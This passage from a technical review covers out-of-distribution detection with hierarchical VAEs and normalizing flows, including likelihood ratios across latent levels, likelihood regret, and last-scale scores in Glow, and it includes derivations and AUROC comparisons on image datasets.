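The absolute values are far too high to serve as estimates of the likelihood. For CIFAR-10, which the model was trained on, the bound for $k=13$ is about ten times the size of the raw image. It is also hard to tell from averages how often a detector would be right. The original experiment includes histograms but no AUROCs, and Havtorn and colleagues later observed that the histograms for the two datasets seem to overlap heavily.

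The second test was less informative because the ordinary ELBO of a six-layer BIVA trained on FashionMNIST already ranked the datasets correctly, at 94 nats per image for clothing and 129 for MNIST digits. The model that Havtorn's group later trained on FashionMNIST ranked them the wrong way round, at 0.420 bits per dimension for clothing and 0.317 for digits. Its clothing figure equals about 228 nats per image, more than twice BIVA's 94, so the two groups probably prepared the images differently.

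### Lower latents that fit unfamiliar images

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) found in *Likelihood Regret* that a VAE can reconstruct novel images very well. A VAE trained on CIFAR-10 did so with house numbers, and one trained on FashionMNIST did so with digits. These results contradicted the assumption, common in earlier anomaly detectors, that a VAE would reconstruct novel images badly.

How well a hierarchical VAE reconstructs an image depends on which layers of latents the encoder infers from that image. Havtorn's group found that the lower latents of a model trained on clothing reconstruct digits well, but the upper latents alone do not. They therefore expect novel images to receive high likelihoods.

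Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with An Adaptive Likelihood Ratio on Informative Hierarchical VAE*, show the change level by level in a five-layer model trained on FashionMNIST. When the encoder infers all the layers, or all but the lowest, the reconstructions of digits are surprisingly good. When the model generates the lowest two layers itself, the digits start to take on the shapes of clothing. With three or four generated layers, all the reconstructions look almost the same, whether the input was a digit or a shirt, because the top layers of this model have collapsed. The useful range of $k$ therefore has two ends. If $k$ is too low, the inferred latents can still describe anything, and if it is too high, they describe nothing. (Work from 2022 onwards tried to make the upper layers carry more.)

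Havtorn's group also give a mathematical argument that the lower layers should dominate the likelihood. They treat the decoder as a deterministic function that expands a small latent vector into an image in $L$ steps, each with a larger output than the last. The likelihood then takes a form similar to a flow's:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z_L) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log\det J_i^{\top}J_i,$$

where $J_i$ is the Jacobian of step $i$. Determinants tend to scale exponentially with the size of the matrix, so the largest layers, which are nearest the pixels, should contribute most to the sum.

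This argument is suggestive at best for the models they trained, and the reconstructions are better evidence. The argument assumes that every layer is at least as large as the one above it, with the image largest of all, but the lowest latent layer of their CIFAR-10 model has more than ten times as many variables as the image has values. Also, a large term matters for detection only if it varies between images, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking.

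### A ratio between two bounds

Havtorn's group kept the upper-level bound but stopped using it as a score in its own right. A low $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$ can mean that the upper latents fail to predict the image, but it can also mean that the image is complex and would take many bits under any model. To remove the second effect, they subtract the bound from the ordinary ELBO:

$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}^{>k}(x).$$

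Each bound equals the true log-likelihood minus a KL divergence, so $\log p_\theta(x)$ cancels:

$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(z_{\le k}\mid z_{>k})\,q_\phi(z_{>k}\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)\big).$$

Both divergences measure how far an approximate posterior over the latent variables is from the true one. The first approximation uses the image only for the upper layers, and the second uses it for all layers. A high score means the approximation is much worse when it doesn't use the image for the lower layers. The detector treats images with high scores as novel.

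A different way of writing the score shows what it rewards. If both bounds use the same distribution for the upper latents, their prior terms cancel as well, which leaves

$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p,q}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big]}_{\text{gain in reconstruction}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z_{\le k}\mid z_{>k},x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z_{\le k}\mid z_{>k})\big)\big]}_{\text{cost of the added information}},$$

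where $\mathbb{E}_{p,q}$ takes the lower latents from the conditional prior. The score is therefore the net gain in log-likelihood from inferring the lower latents from the image. How unusual the upper latents are under their own prior has no direct effect. An image with a very improbable top layer can get a low score if that layer predicts the lower ones well.

Li and colleagues simplify the ratio further. If the encoder matches the true posterior of the lower latents, then

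$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x) \approx \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z_{>k}\mid x)}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(z_{\le k}\mid z_{>k})\,\|\,q_\phi(z_{\le k}\mid z_{>k},x)\big)\big].$$

The ELBO contains the same two distributions in the opposite order, and the order makes a big difference. Suppose the upper layers predict that a lower latent has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the encoder infers mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 from the image. The ELBO's divergence, from the encoder's distribution to the prior, is 1.8 nats, but the divergence in the ratio is 47.2 nats. The score is high even though the predicted distribution had the right mean and was only too wide. This helps explain why the upper-level bounds reach tens of bits per dimension even for familiar images. It also means that the ratio partly depends on how precisely an image determines its lower latents.

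### More samples for the ELBO

The second KL divergence in the ratio measures the encoder's own error. It lowers the score of any image that the encoder handles badly, which is the wrong direction if novel images are the ones it handles badly. Havtorn's group reduce this error by tightening the ELBO with $S$ encoder samples $z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(S)}$, a technique called importance weighting:

$$\mathcal{L}_S(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{p_\theta(x,z^{(s)})}{q_\phi(z^{(s)}\mid x)}\right].$$

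As $S$ grows, $\mathcal{L}_S$ approaches the true log-likelihood and the second divergence goes to zero. The score $\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}_S = \mathcal{L}_S - \mathcal{L}^{>k}$ then approaches the first divergence alone.

Scoring an image takes the following steps, starting from a hierarchical VAE trained on familiar images in the usual way.

1. Sample all the latent layers from the encoder, $S$ times, and compute $\mathcal{L}_S(x)$.
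2. Run the encoder again, but pass only means through the lowest $k$ layers, and sample $z_{>k}$.
3. Sample $z_k$ from the conditional prior given $z_{k+1}$, then continue down to $z_1$.
4. Compute $\log p_\theta(x\mid z) + \log p_\theta(z_{>k}) - \log q_\phi(z_{>k}\mid x)$, and average over repeated samples to estimate $\mathcal{L}^{>k}(x)$.
5. Subtract the second bound from the first, and flag the image if the difference exceeds a threshold set on held-out familiar images.

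The result varies a little between runs because it depends on random samples. The two bounds share some terms, so their errors partly cancel in the difference, and drawing more samples reduces the remaining error. The method needs only one trained model and can score a batch that mixes familiar and novel images, whereas some earlier detectors could only score a whole batch at once.

### A worked example with one number per layer

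A tiny model makes the score easy to calculate by hand. Let

$$z_2\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1),\qquad z_1\mid z_2\sim\mathcal{N}(z_2,1),\qquad x\mid z_1\sim\mathcal{N}(z_1,1),$$

and suppose the encoder computes exact posteriors. Each step adds a variance of 1, so familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 3. By Bayes' rule,

$$z_2\mid x\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(\tfrac{x}{3},\tfrac{2}{3}\right),\qquad z_1\mid z_2,x\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(\tfrac{z_2+x}{2},\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

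The encoder makes no error, so the second KL divergence is zero and the simplified form is exact. For a fixed $z_2$, the divergence between the prediction from above and the posterior is

$$\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathcal{N}(z_2,1)\,\Big\|\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(\tfrac{z_2+x}{2},\tfrac12\right)\right) = \frac{1-\log 2}{2} + \frac{(x-z_2)^2}{4}.$$

Averaging over $z_2$ gives $\mathbb{E}[(x-z_2)^2] = \tfrac{4}{9}x^2+\tfrac{2}{3}$, and therefore

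$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>1}(x) = 0.320 + \frac{x^2}{9}.$$

The score is 0.320 nats at $x=0$ and 1.320 nats at $x=3$. At $x=3$, the upper latent has a posterior mean of 1, so the model predicts a value of about 1 for $z_1$, but the value inferred from the input is about 2. This gap equals $x/3$, so it widens as the input moves away from the familiar range, and the score grows with the square of the gap. The score is still 0.320 nats at $x=0$, where the two means are equal, because the prediction from the upper latent is less precise than the inference from the input.

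The net gain gives the same numbers. At $x=3$, inferring $z_1$ from the input improves the reconstruction by 2.00 nats and requires 0.68 nats of information. At $x=0$, it improves the reconstruction by 0.50 nats and requires 0.18.

However, the negative log-likelihood in this example is $1.468 + x^2/6$, which also grows with $x^2$, so it ranks all inputs in the same order as the ratio. The example therefore does not show that the ratio detects novelty better than the likelihood. The two scores can differ only in a richer model, where one image may be more probable than another even though its upper latents predict its lower ones less well.

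### The models behind the results

Havtorn and colleagues trained a plain bottom-up hierarchical VAE, which they call HVAE, and a ten-layer BIVA. For greyscale images, the HVAE has three latent layers: a 14×14 grid with 8 numbers at each position, then vectors of 16 and 8 numbers. The CIFAR-10 version has four layers according to the main text, but the appendix lists sizes for only three. In their BIVA, the lowest three layers are 16×16 grids and the upper seven are vectors that shrink from 42 numbers to 30. Researchers are still studying how to divide the latent variables among layers, and *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs* (2025) examines this question for OOD detection.

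To guard against posterior collapse, they added skip connections around individual layers in both the encoder and the decoder, and let each layer carry up to 2 nats of information without a penalty early in training. They chose bottom-up inference because it lets the top latents depend on samples from all the layers below, which they suspect helps those latents represent content. They note that top-down models are easier to train, but leave open whether such models would be worse at detecting novel content.

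For grey images, the training data was FashionMNIST, converted to pure black and white, and the novel data was MNIST. For colour images, the training data was CIFAR-10 and the novel data was SVHN. Each pair was also tested in reverse, with a model trained on the second dataset and the first as the novel data. These are the AUROCs for the HVAE with 1,000 importance samples.

| Score | FashionMNIST model, MNIST novel | CIFAR-10 model, SVHN novel | MNIST model, FashionMNIST novel | SVHN model, CIFAR-10 novel |
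|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{L}$ | 0.268 | 0.083 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| $\mathcal{L}^{>1}$ | 0.593 | 0.097 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| $\mathcal{L}^{>2}$ | 0.712 | 0.693 | 0.981 | 0.746 |
| $\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}$, reported $k$ | 0.986 ($k=1$) | 0.811 ($k=2$) | 0.999 ($k=1$) | 0.939 ($k=1$) |

The upper-level bound $\mathcal{L}^{>2}$ corrects much of the failure on the first two pairs, but it is not a good detector. On the colour images, using it raises the result from 0.083 to 0.693 in one direction and lowers it from 0.992 to 0.746 in the other. So the bound removes most of the bias towards plain images, but it also separates the two datasets much less well in the direction where that bias helped.

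The ratio does better than the bound on both of the difficult pairs. On the reversed pairs it does slightly worse than the ordinary ELBO, most visibly for the SVHN model, where the AUROC drops from 0.992 to 0.939. This is a reasonable trade-off, since nobody knows in advance whether the novel images will be simpler or more complex than the training data.

Importance weighting helped somewhat on the first pair, raising the AUROC from 0.964 with one sample to 0.984 with 250. A threshold that catches 80% of the digits wrongly flags 3.6% of the clothing with one sample and 1.3% with 250.

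Replacing the plain HVAE with BIVA raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.811 to 0.891. BIVA also had the better likelihood on CIFAR-10 (3.46 bits per dimension against 3.74), and Havtorn's group suggest that still larger models might detect novel images better. Two models are not enough to establish that, particularly as they differ in depth and design as well as in likelihood. Even BIVA wrongly flags 17% of the CIFAR-10 images when it catches 80% of the SVHN images, and the plain HVAE wrongly flags 39%.

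They also checked that the score does not simply separate training images from held-out ones, a problem that had inflated some of Serrà and colleagues' results. On familiar images, the ratio's AUROC stayed between 0.469 and 0.515 across the four training datasets.

### Black letters and white letters

Havtorn's group also tested the model trained on FashionMNIST on several other greyscale datasets. One of them, Omniglot, contains handwritten characters from many alphabets, drawn in black on white. FashionMNIST images have a black background, which makes the original Omniglot images artificially easy to detect, so the group also tested a version with the colours inverted. They did the same with SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys.

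| Novel images | $\mathcal{L}$ | $\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}$ | Reported $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotMNIST (letters in many typefaces) | 0.916 | 0.998 | 1 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.690 | 0.974 | 1 |
| Omniglot | 0.898 | 1.000 | 2 |
| Omniglot, inverted | 0.261 | 0.954 | 1 |
| SmallNORB | 0.982 | 0.999 | 2 |
| SmallNORB, inverted | 0.965 | 0.941 | 2 |

The two Omniglot rows contain the same characters, with the colours inverted in one of them. Inverting the colours took the ELBO from a fairly good detector to one much worse than chance, while the ratio's performance fell only from 1.000 to 0.954. This is some of the clearest evidence that the ratio depends less than the ELBO on an image's overall brightness. It is weaker evidence that the ratio responds to content, because letters still differ from clothing in how much of the frame they fill and how thin their lines are.

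Inverted SmallNORB is an exception to the general improvement. On this dataset, the ratio does slightly worse than the ordinary ELBO, and the upper-level bound $\mathcal{L}^{>1}$ does better than both, scoring 0.997.

### Which level to use

For the last column of the table, Havtorn's group computed the ratio for every $k$ and reported the ratio with the highest AUROC on each novel dataset. This is a problem because choosing $k$ this way requires the novel images. Li and colleagues call it cherry-picking, and unreasonable for a method that is supposed to be unsupervised.

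How much the choice of $k$ matters depends on the pair of datasets. With their own three-layer model, Li's group got an AUROC of 0.975 for $k=1$ and 0.974 for $k=2$ when FashionMNIST was familiar and MNIST novel. With CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they got 0.684 for $k=1$ and 0.930 for $k=2$.

Havtorn's group reports average bounds that suggest a bad choice can be even worse. Subtracting these bounds gives the average ratio for each dataset, in bits per dimension. The detector works only if the second number in each pair is higher than the first.

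| Model and datasets | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HVAE, FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.06 / 0.28 | 0.16 / 0.56 | – |
| HVAE, CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 14.1 / 7.6 | 50.6 / 61.4 | 72.0 / 91.3 |
| BIVA, CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 5.3 / 4.3 | 16.2 / 22.8 | 33.8 / 56.7 |

On the grey images, novel images get a higher average ratio than familiar ones for every $k$. On the colour images, both models give familiar photographs a higher average ratio than house numbers when $k=1$. Someone who tuned $k$ on FashionMNIST and MNIST would choose 1, and their detector would then tend to flag the familiar photographs rather than the house numbers.

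The averages also do not show which of the remaining levels is best. For BIVA, the gap between the datasets' averages is wider at $k=3$ than at $k=2$, but the reported choice is $k=2$, since AUROC also depends on how much the two distributions overlap. With $k=2$, the encoder still infers $z_3$, which in this BIVA is a 16×16 grid. The "upper levels" that give the best result on SVHN therefore include a layer that can hold a lot of spatial detail.

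Havtorn's group describe a rule that needs no novel data. For each $k$, it computes the distribution of the ratio on held-out familiar images. A new image counts as novel if its ratio differs significantly from that distribution for at least one $k$. If it differs for several, the rule uses the $k$ with the largest difference. This could work, but the reported AUROCs do not test it. They count only high ratios as signs of novelty, while the rule also flags unusually low ones. Checking more values of $k$ gives each familiar image more chances to trigger a false alarm. For example, three thresholds that each flag 5% of familiar images could together flag up to 15%.

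### Likelihood regret

The closest competitor needs no hierarchy. Xiao and colleagues work with a VAE that has a single latent layer of 100 numbers, and measure how badly its encoder handles each image. During training, the encoder learns to produce good latent distributions for familiar images, but it has had no practice on novel ones. So they freeze the decoder, search for the latent distribution that suits the individual image best, and record the improvement. They call this improvement the likelihood regret:

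$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \max_{\mu,\sigma}\,\mathcal{L}(x;\mu,\sigma) - \mathcal{L}\big(x;\mu_\phi(x),\sigma_\phi(x)\big),$$

where $\mu_\phi(x)$ and $\sigma_\phi(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation from the trained encoder. A high regret marks an image as novel.

Regret is also a difference between two bounds on the same log-likelihood, so $\log p_\theta(x)$ cancels here too, leaving the difference between the encoder's error before and after the search. Regret therefore isolates an error that an ordinary ELBO mixes with the likelihood. The hierarchical ratio instead compares the encoder with the model's own predictions from the upper levels, and the encoder's error is an unwanted effect to remove with more samples.

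The search can adjust $\mu$ and $\sigma$ directly or retrain the whole encoder on the one image. Retraining the encoder for 100 steps worked slightly better, with AUROCs of 0.988 on MNIST and 0.875 on SVHN. The ordinary likelihood of the same models gave 0.201 and 0.193.

The decoder has to stay fixed. When Xiao's group retrained it as well, the AUROC fell to 0.124 on MNIST and 0.195 on SVHN, because a decoder can adapt to any single image, familiar or not. With the decoder fixed, the small latent layer limits how much the search can improve the score.

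Likelihood regret requires a separate optimisation for every image, which Xiao's group timed at under 0.3 seconds. Havtorn's group consider this a disadvantage, because their likelihood ratio needs only forward passes and can be computed for images in batches.

### How the ratio compares

The table lists the AUROCs of the main unsupervised scores on the two standard pairs. The first two, both from 2019, are Ren and colleagues' background-model ratio and Serrà and colleagues' compression-based correction.

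| Score | Model | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background-model ratio | PixelCNN++ | 0.994 | 0.931 |
| Background-model ratio | one-layer VAE | 0.924 | 0.265 |
| Compression-based correction | Glow | 0.998 | 0.950 |
| Compression-based correction | HVAE | – | 0.833 |
| Likelihood regret | one-layer VAE | 0.988 | 0.875 |
| $\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}$ | HVAE | 0.984 | 0.811 |
| $\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}$ | BIVA | – | 0.891 |

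The hierarchical ratio is not the best score in either column. Havtorn's group compare it directly only with methods they classify as making no assumptions about novel data, which excludes both 2019 corrections. Excluding Ren and colleagues' method is fair to the extent that they tuned it on a third dataset of novel images. Excluding the compression-based correction is less fair, since a general-purpose compressor is built without the novel images, whereas the choice of $k$ depended on them.

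The two older corrections transfer poorly to VAEs. The background-model ratio's detection performance on SVHN falls from 0.931 to 0.265 when a one-layer VAE replaces PixelCNN++. Xiao and colleagues attribute such failures to the small latent layer, which smooths out individual pixels and so weakens the contrast between the main model and the background model.

Correcting for compressed size fails on VAEs for a related reason. In their tests, random noise took 5.3 more bits per dimension than CIFAR-10 images under Glow, but only 1.9 more under a VAE. Noise also has a much larger compressed size, and subtracting it more than cancels the VAE's smaller gap. With PNG compression, the corrected score almost always rated noise as more familiar than photographs, with an AUROC of 0.032.

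The compression-corrected score also does poorly when the training images are the plainer ones. When Xiao's group trained Glow on SVHN and used this score to detect CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.518. The ordinary likelihood works well on this pair, so the correction removes the difference that separates the two datasets. On the same pair, regret reaches 0.924 and Havtorn's ratio 0.939. The strongest point in favour of the two VAE scores is that they work in both directions, which matters more than a few hundredths of AUROC on SVHN.

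However, Havtorn's group say that their score relies on a difference in high-level features and would probably fail if the images differed only in low-level statistics. For that case they propose, but did not test, a complementary bound, $\mathcal{L}^{<l}$, which is computed by inferring the lower layers from the image and sampling the upper ones from the prior.

Results on photographs are less encouraging. Xiao's group also tested their CIFAR-10 model on CelebA's faces and on LSUN's photographs of scenes and objects. Regret's results fell to 0.714 on CelebA and 0.691 on LSUN, and none of the other scores they tried did better. They attribute this to the photographs' texture, which resembles CIFAR-10's.

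## 2020: Scoring images from the coarse scales of a flow

In 2020 two groups studied why flows give some novel images such high likelihoods. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, argue that a flow reaches high likelihood by predicting some pixels from others, which it can do about as well for novel images as for familiar ones. Schirrmeister and colleagues gave a similar explanation in the same month and built a detector that uses only the last scale's contribution to the likelihood.

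### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

In a coupling layer, the shift amounts to a prediction $m(a)$ of the values in $b$ from the unchanged part $a$:

$$b' = \big(b - m(a)\big)\odot\exp\big(s(a)\big).$$

This is the same layer as in RealNVP, with $t(a) = -m(a)\odot\exp(s(a))$. If $b'$ went straight to the standard Gaussian, each value in $b$ would contribute

$$\log p(b_j\mid a) = s_j - \tfrac12\,(b_j - m_j)^2 e^{2s_j} - \tfrac12\log 2\pi.$$

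A large $s_j$ raises the first term but also magnifies the prediction error in the second, so it increases the likelihood only where the layer's prediction is accurate. If the typical error halves everywhere and $s$ grows to match, the log-likelihood rises by one bit per predicted value. Half of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,536 values, so the gain is 1,536 bits, far more than the gain from knowing the class.

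A pixel is easy to predict accurately from adjacent pixels. RealNVP's first layers divide the image like a checkerboard, so every pixel in $b$ has neighbours in $a$. A squeeze then puts neighbouring pixels in different channels, and later layers divide those channels, so they also predict pixels from their neighbours.

Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the predictions of a small flow trained on FashionMNIST. It predicted the hidden pixels well for clothing, but also for MNIST digits, which it had never seen. The values of $s$ were largest in flat areas, where a pixel surrounded by black is almost certain to be black. This could plausibly explain the earlier finding that plain images and large backgrounds get high likelihoods.

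They then tested a three-layer flow that could not rely on neighbouring pixels. The first layer had to predict the bottom half of the image from the top half, the second the top from the bottom, and the third the bottom from the top again. The first layer did badly, as expected, but the second and third predicted their halves almost perfectly, even for digits.

A network trained on clothing could not predict the top half of a digit from the bottom half alone. The second layer could do so because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the values of the bottom half. Kirichenko and colleagues call this coupling layer co-adaptation. They suspect that it also happens with the standard masks, where it is harder to see.

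### Outlines in the latent variables

If a flow represented images by their content, its latent variables should not look like the image. To check, Kirichenko and colleagues undid the squeezes so that each latent variable returned to the position of its pixel. In a flow trained on FashionMNIST, the latents of an MNIST digit looked noisy, but the digit's edges were still recognisable. The edges became clear when the latents were averaged over 40 draws of the small noise that makes pixel values continuous. A flow trained on CelebA also preserved the outlines of house numbers and some outlines of the faces.

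In another test, they encoded an image with the CelebA flow, resampled the latent variables for a 10×10 square in the centre, and decoded the result. A face appeared in the square, even in images from SVHN and CIFAR-10, while the rest of the image barely changed. The flow had therefore learned a good deal about faces. It still assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to CelebA's faces, with an AUROC of 0.063, so knowledge of faces evidently contributed few bits to the likelihood compared with predicting smooth areas.

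### Changing what the layers can predict

Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a flow can clearly separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN when it is trained to raise the likelihood of the first and lower that of the second. But this separation did not extend to other novel datasets. The same flow gave CelebA images likelihoods similar to those of CIFAR-10, and a flow trained against CelebA instead gave SVHN images likelihoods similar to those of CIFAR-10.

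The ordinary training objective does not depend on this separation. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and finite training set, another density exists that has the same value at every training image and an arbitrarily high value at any finite set of novel images. The proof keeps the density unchanged in tiny balls around the training images and moves the remaining probability to the novel ones. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so only the flow's inductive biases, which come from its architecture and training procedure, can favour one over the other.

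They tried two changes to the architecture. The first was a "cycle-mask", which divides the image into quadrants and predicts each from the previous one. Pixels can't use their immediate neighbours, except along the borders between quadrants, and hidden information has to pass through four layers before it returns to the quadrant it came from. With this mask, clothing got higher likelihoods on average than digits, but faces still got slightly lower likelihoods than house numbers.

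The second change was a bottleneck in the networks that compute $s$ and $t$, which forces their internal signal through a few dimensions. For a flow trained on FashionMNIST, narrowing the bottleneck from 100 dimensions to 10 lowered the likelihood of digits but barely changed that of clothing. In the narrowest version, the middle layers' predictions for a digit began to resemble clothing. Something similar happened to digits in the hierarchical VAE of Li and colleagues when the model generated its lower layers. The bottleneck helped less for a flow trained on CelebA, where SVHN images still had slightly higher likelihoods than CelebA images.

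Both results come from histograms, without AUROCs, so they are hard to compare with those of other detectors. Schirrmeister and colleagues do give AUROCs for a related change. They replaced the convolutions in Glow, which process small neighbourhoods, with fully connected layers, and trained it on FashionMNIST. The likelihoods became much worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9, but the AUROC for detecting MNIST images rose from 0.15 to 0.81.

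### Flows on pretrained features

Another option is to train an unmodified flow on image features instead of pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues passed each image through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and trained RealNVP on the 1,792 features it produced.

| Training data | Novel data | AUROC, pixels | AUROC, features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
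| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | 1.000 |

The features have more than half as many dimensions as the images, so having fewer variables does not fully explain the improvement. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that flows can detect novel images when their input already represents content. They found a similar pattern in two tables of particle physics measurements, where flows trained on one class of event detected the other with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.88.

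These results are strong, but the detector is no longer unsupervised in the sense of the earlier sections. EfficientNet learned its features from a large collection of photographs with labels that people chose because they describe objects. The experiment also has no baseline that uses the features without a flow, so it doesn't show how much the flow contributed. Even with these features, the result for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was only 0.733.

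### How local the likelihood is

Schirrmeister and colleagues measured how well purely local models could reproduce Glow's ranking of images. They subtracted from each pixel the average of its 3×3 neighbourhood, made a histogram of these differences, and scored an image by adding up the log-probabilities of its pixels. This crude score had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihood. Small Glow models limited to separate 8×8 patches had correlations above 0.95.

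They also mixed pairs of images using the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each mixture combined the strengths of one image's waves with the positions of the other's. To a person, the mixture looks like the image that supplied the positions. But its likelihood correlated above 0.8 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the strengths, and below 0.05 with that of the other image.

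So the likelihood of the whole image depends mostly on local statistics that natural images share. Kirichenko's group responded by changing the flow or its input, while Schirrmeister and colleagues kept an ordinary Glow and looked for the part of its likelihood that depends less on those statistics.

### The likelihood of each scale

The log-likelihood of a three-scale Glow is the sum $c_1(x) + c_2(x) + c_3(x)$, in which each log-determinant belongs to the scale whose layers produce it. The detector uses only the last term,

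$$c_3(x) = \log p(z_3) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial z_3}{\partial h_2}\right|,$$

and treats a low value as a sign of novelty.

The last term, $c_3(x)$, is the log-density that the model assigns to $h_2$, the 768 numbers left after the first two scales have removed $z_1$ and $z_2$. This follows from the change-of-variables formula, because the third scale is a small flow that maps $h_2$ to $z_3$. The score therefore leaves out how the first two scales stretch volume and how probable $z_1$ and $z_2$ are, although it still depends on the coordinates that those scales happen to produce for $h_2$.

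A small example shows why this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a flow turns a 4×4 block of grey pixels into one average and 15 detail variables, which after rescaling are all standard Gaussians for familiar blocks. Each variable $z$ lowers the log-likelihood by $z^2/2$. For a familiar block, this averages 0.5 nats per variable, or 8 nats in total. For a perfectly flat block whose average is two standard deviations from the mean, the total is only 2 nats, all from the average, because the details are zero. The flat block's log-likelihood is therefore 6 nats above that of a typical familiar block, but its coarse score, which uses only the average, is 1.5 nats below.

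The coarse score is correct here only because the block has an unusual brightness. A coarse scale can respond to an image's overall colour or contrast just as well as to the objects in it, so finding out what Glow's last scale encodes requires a test.

Schirrmeister and colleagues ran two such tests. In the first, they combined $z_3$ from a CIFAR-10 image with $z_1$ and $z_2$ from an SVHN image, and then did the reverse. In the examples they show, the object in the decoded image always came from the image that supplied $z_3$. In the second, they held $z_3$ fixed and adjusted $z_1$ and $z_2$ to maximize the likelihood. This blurred away the local detail and left only the overall shape.

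The last scale also depends more on the training data. Full likelihoods from Glow models trained on different datasets had an average correlation of 0.99, so they ranked images in almost the same order. For $c_3$ the correlation was 0.26. A detector needs this dependence, because a score that is the same for every training set cannot show what is unfamiliar to a particular model. But the first two scales vary much more from image to image, so they dominate the sum.

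### The last scale alone

These are the AUROCs for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN or LSUN's photographs as the novel images.

| Part of the log-likelihood | SVHN | LSUN |
|---|---|---|
| All scales | 0.088 | 0.693 |
| First scale, $c_1$ | 0.070 | 0.703 |
| Second scale, $c_2$ | 0.135 | 0.565 |
| Last scale, $c_3$ | 0.929 | 0.828 |

On SVHN, using the last scale turns a detector that is almost always wrong into a good one. Its result of 0.929 is higher than the 0.891 that Havtorn and colleagues got from BIVA. The last scale is also a natural default, so nobody had to look at the novel images to choose the level. Computing the score requires no extra computation. The gain is smaller on LSUN, and smaller still on near-distribution tests.

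However, to save time, Schirrmeister and colleagues first trained the Glow model behind these figures on a million pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs from the web, and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. They compare fine-tuning with training from scratch for the overall likelihood and for their ratio score, but not for the last-scale score. The last-scale score needs no second model and no novel images at test time, but this experiment does not show how well it works for a flow trained only on the familiar data.

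For photographs, they also report the last-scale score only for models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and not for a model trained on SVHN, where the ordinary likelihood already detects CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.983. Havtorn and colleagues' upper-level bound was much less accurate in that case, and the last-scale score of a flow might be too.

Brain scans gave a weaker result. With one type of MRI scan as the familiar data and three other types as the novel data, the last scale reached 0.592, compared with 0.533 for the full likelihood. Schirrmeister and colleagues had not expected the last scale to do well here, because the types of scan show the same things but render tissue differently.

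### A ratio against general images

The second method uses the general photographs openly. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the flow trained on familiar images and $p_{\text{g}}$ a flow of the same design trained on Tiny Images. The score is

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{g}}(x)} = \log p_{\text{in}}(x) - \log p_{\text{g}}(x),$$

and a low value marks an image as novel. The idea is close to Ren and colleagues' background-model ratio. They had to find a way of corrupting the training images that destroyed the content and kept the local statistics, whereas here the difficulty lies in finding a suitable general dataset. The general model can then serve for any familiar dataset that is a special case of it.

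The general flow encodes CIFAR-10 test images at 3.41 bits per dimension and the fine-tuned one at 3.36, a difference of only about 150 bits per image out of more than 10,000. The ratio still detects SVHN with an AUROC of 0.939 and LSUN with 0.892. For a flow trained on SVHN, it raises the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.983 to 1.000, so it also works where the ordinary likelihood does.

The two models need the same architecture. When Schirrmeister and colleagues divided Glow's likelihood by that of a PixelCNN++ trained on the same general images, the AUROC on SVHN fell to 0.166. PixelCNN++ predicts photographs much better than Glow does, but its advantage is smaller on house numbers, and this difference outweighed the signal. Using PNG file sizes in place of a general model gave an AUROC of 0.754 on SVHN, but lowered the AUROC of the SVHN-trained flow on CIFAR-10 to 0.744.

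The ratio of the last-scale terms scored 0.836 on SVHN and 0.751 on LSUN, lower than the last scale by itself on both. Schirrmeister and colleagues expected this, because the shared local statistics that the ratio removes are mostly in the earlier scales.

Somewhat surprisingly, the ratio of the first-scale terms detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.846. If the first scale encodes mainly local detail, then local detail separates these two datasets fairly well once a general model has removed what all photographs have in common. The same score gave 0.636 on LSUN, so this does not hold for every far-distribution test.

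On the brain scans, the AUROC depended on the choice of general data. Dividing by the flow trained on Tiny Images gave 0.683, and dividing by one trained on all four types of scan gave 0.783. The second figure is inflated because the general model had trained on the types of scan that counted as novel.

### Training against general images

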